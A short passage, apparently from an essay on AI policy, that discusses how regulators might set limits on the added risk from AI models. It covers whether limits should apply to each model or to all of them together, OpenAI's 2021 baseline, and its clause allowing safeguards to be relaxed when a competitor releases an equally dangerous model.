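A regulator would also have to decide whether a limit applies to each model or to all of them together. If ten companies may each add 0.1 percentage points, the total could rise by a full point even though every company complies. The result also depends on the baseline used to measure an increase. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from 2021 tools, so the comparison doesn't become more lenient as AI improves. But another clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase and OpenAI's protections remain stronger than the competitor's. Once one unsafe model is available, a second may add very little risk, so a limit on each company's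 *additional* risk could permit many releases that nobody would have accepted if they had come first.
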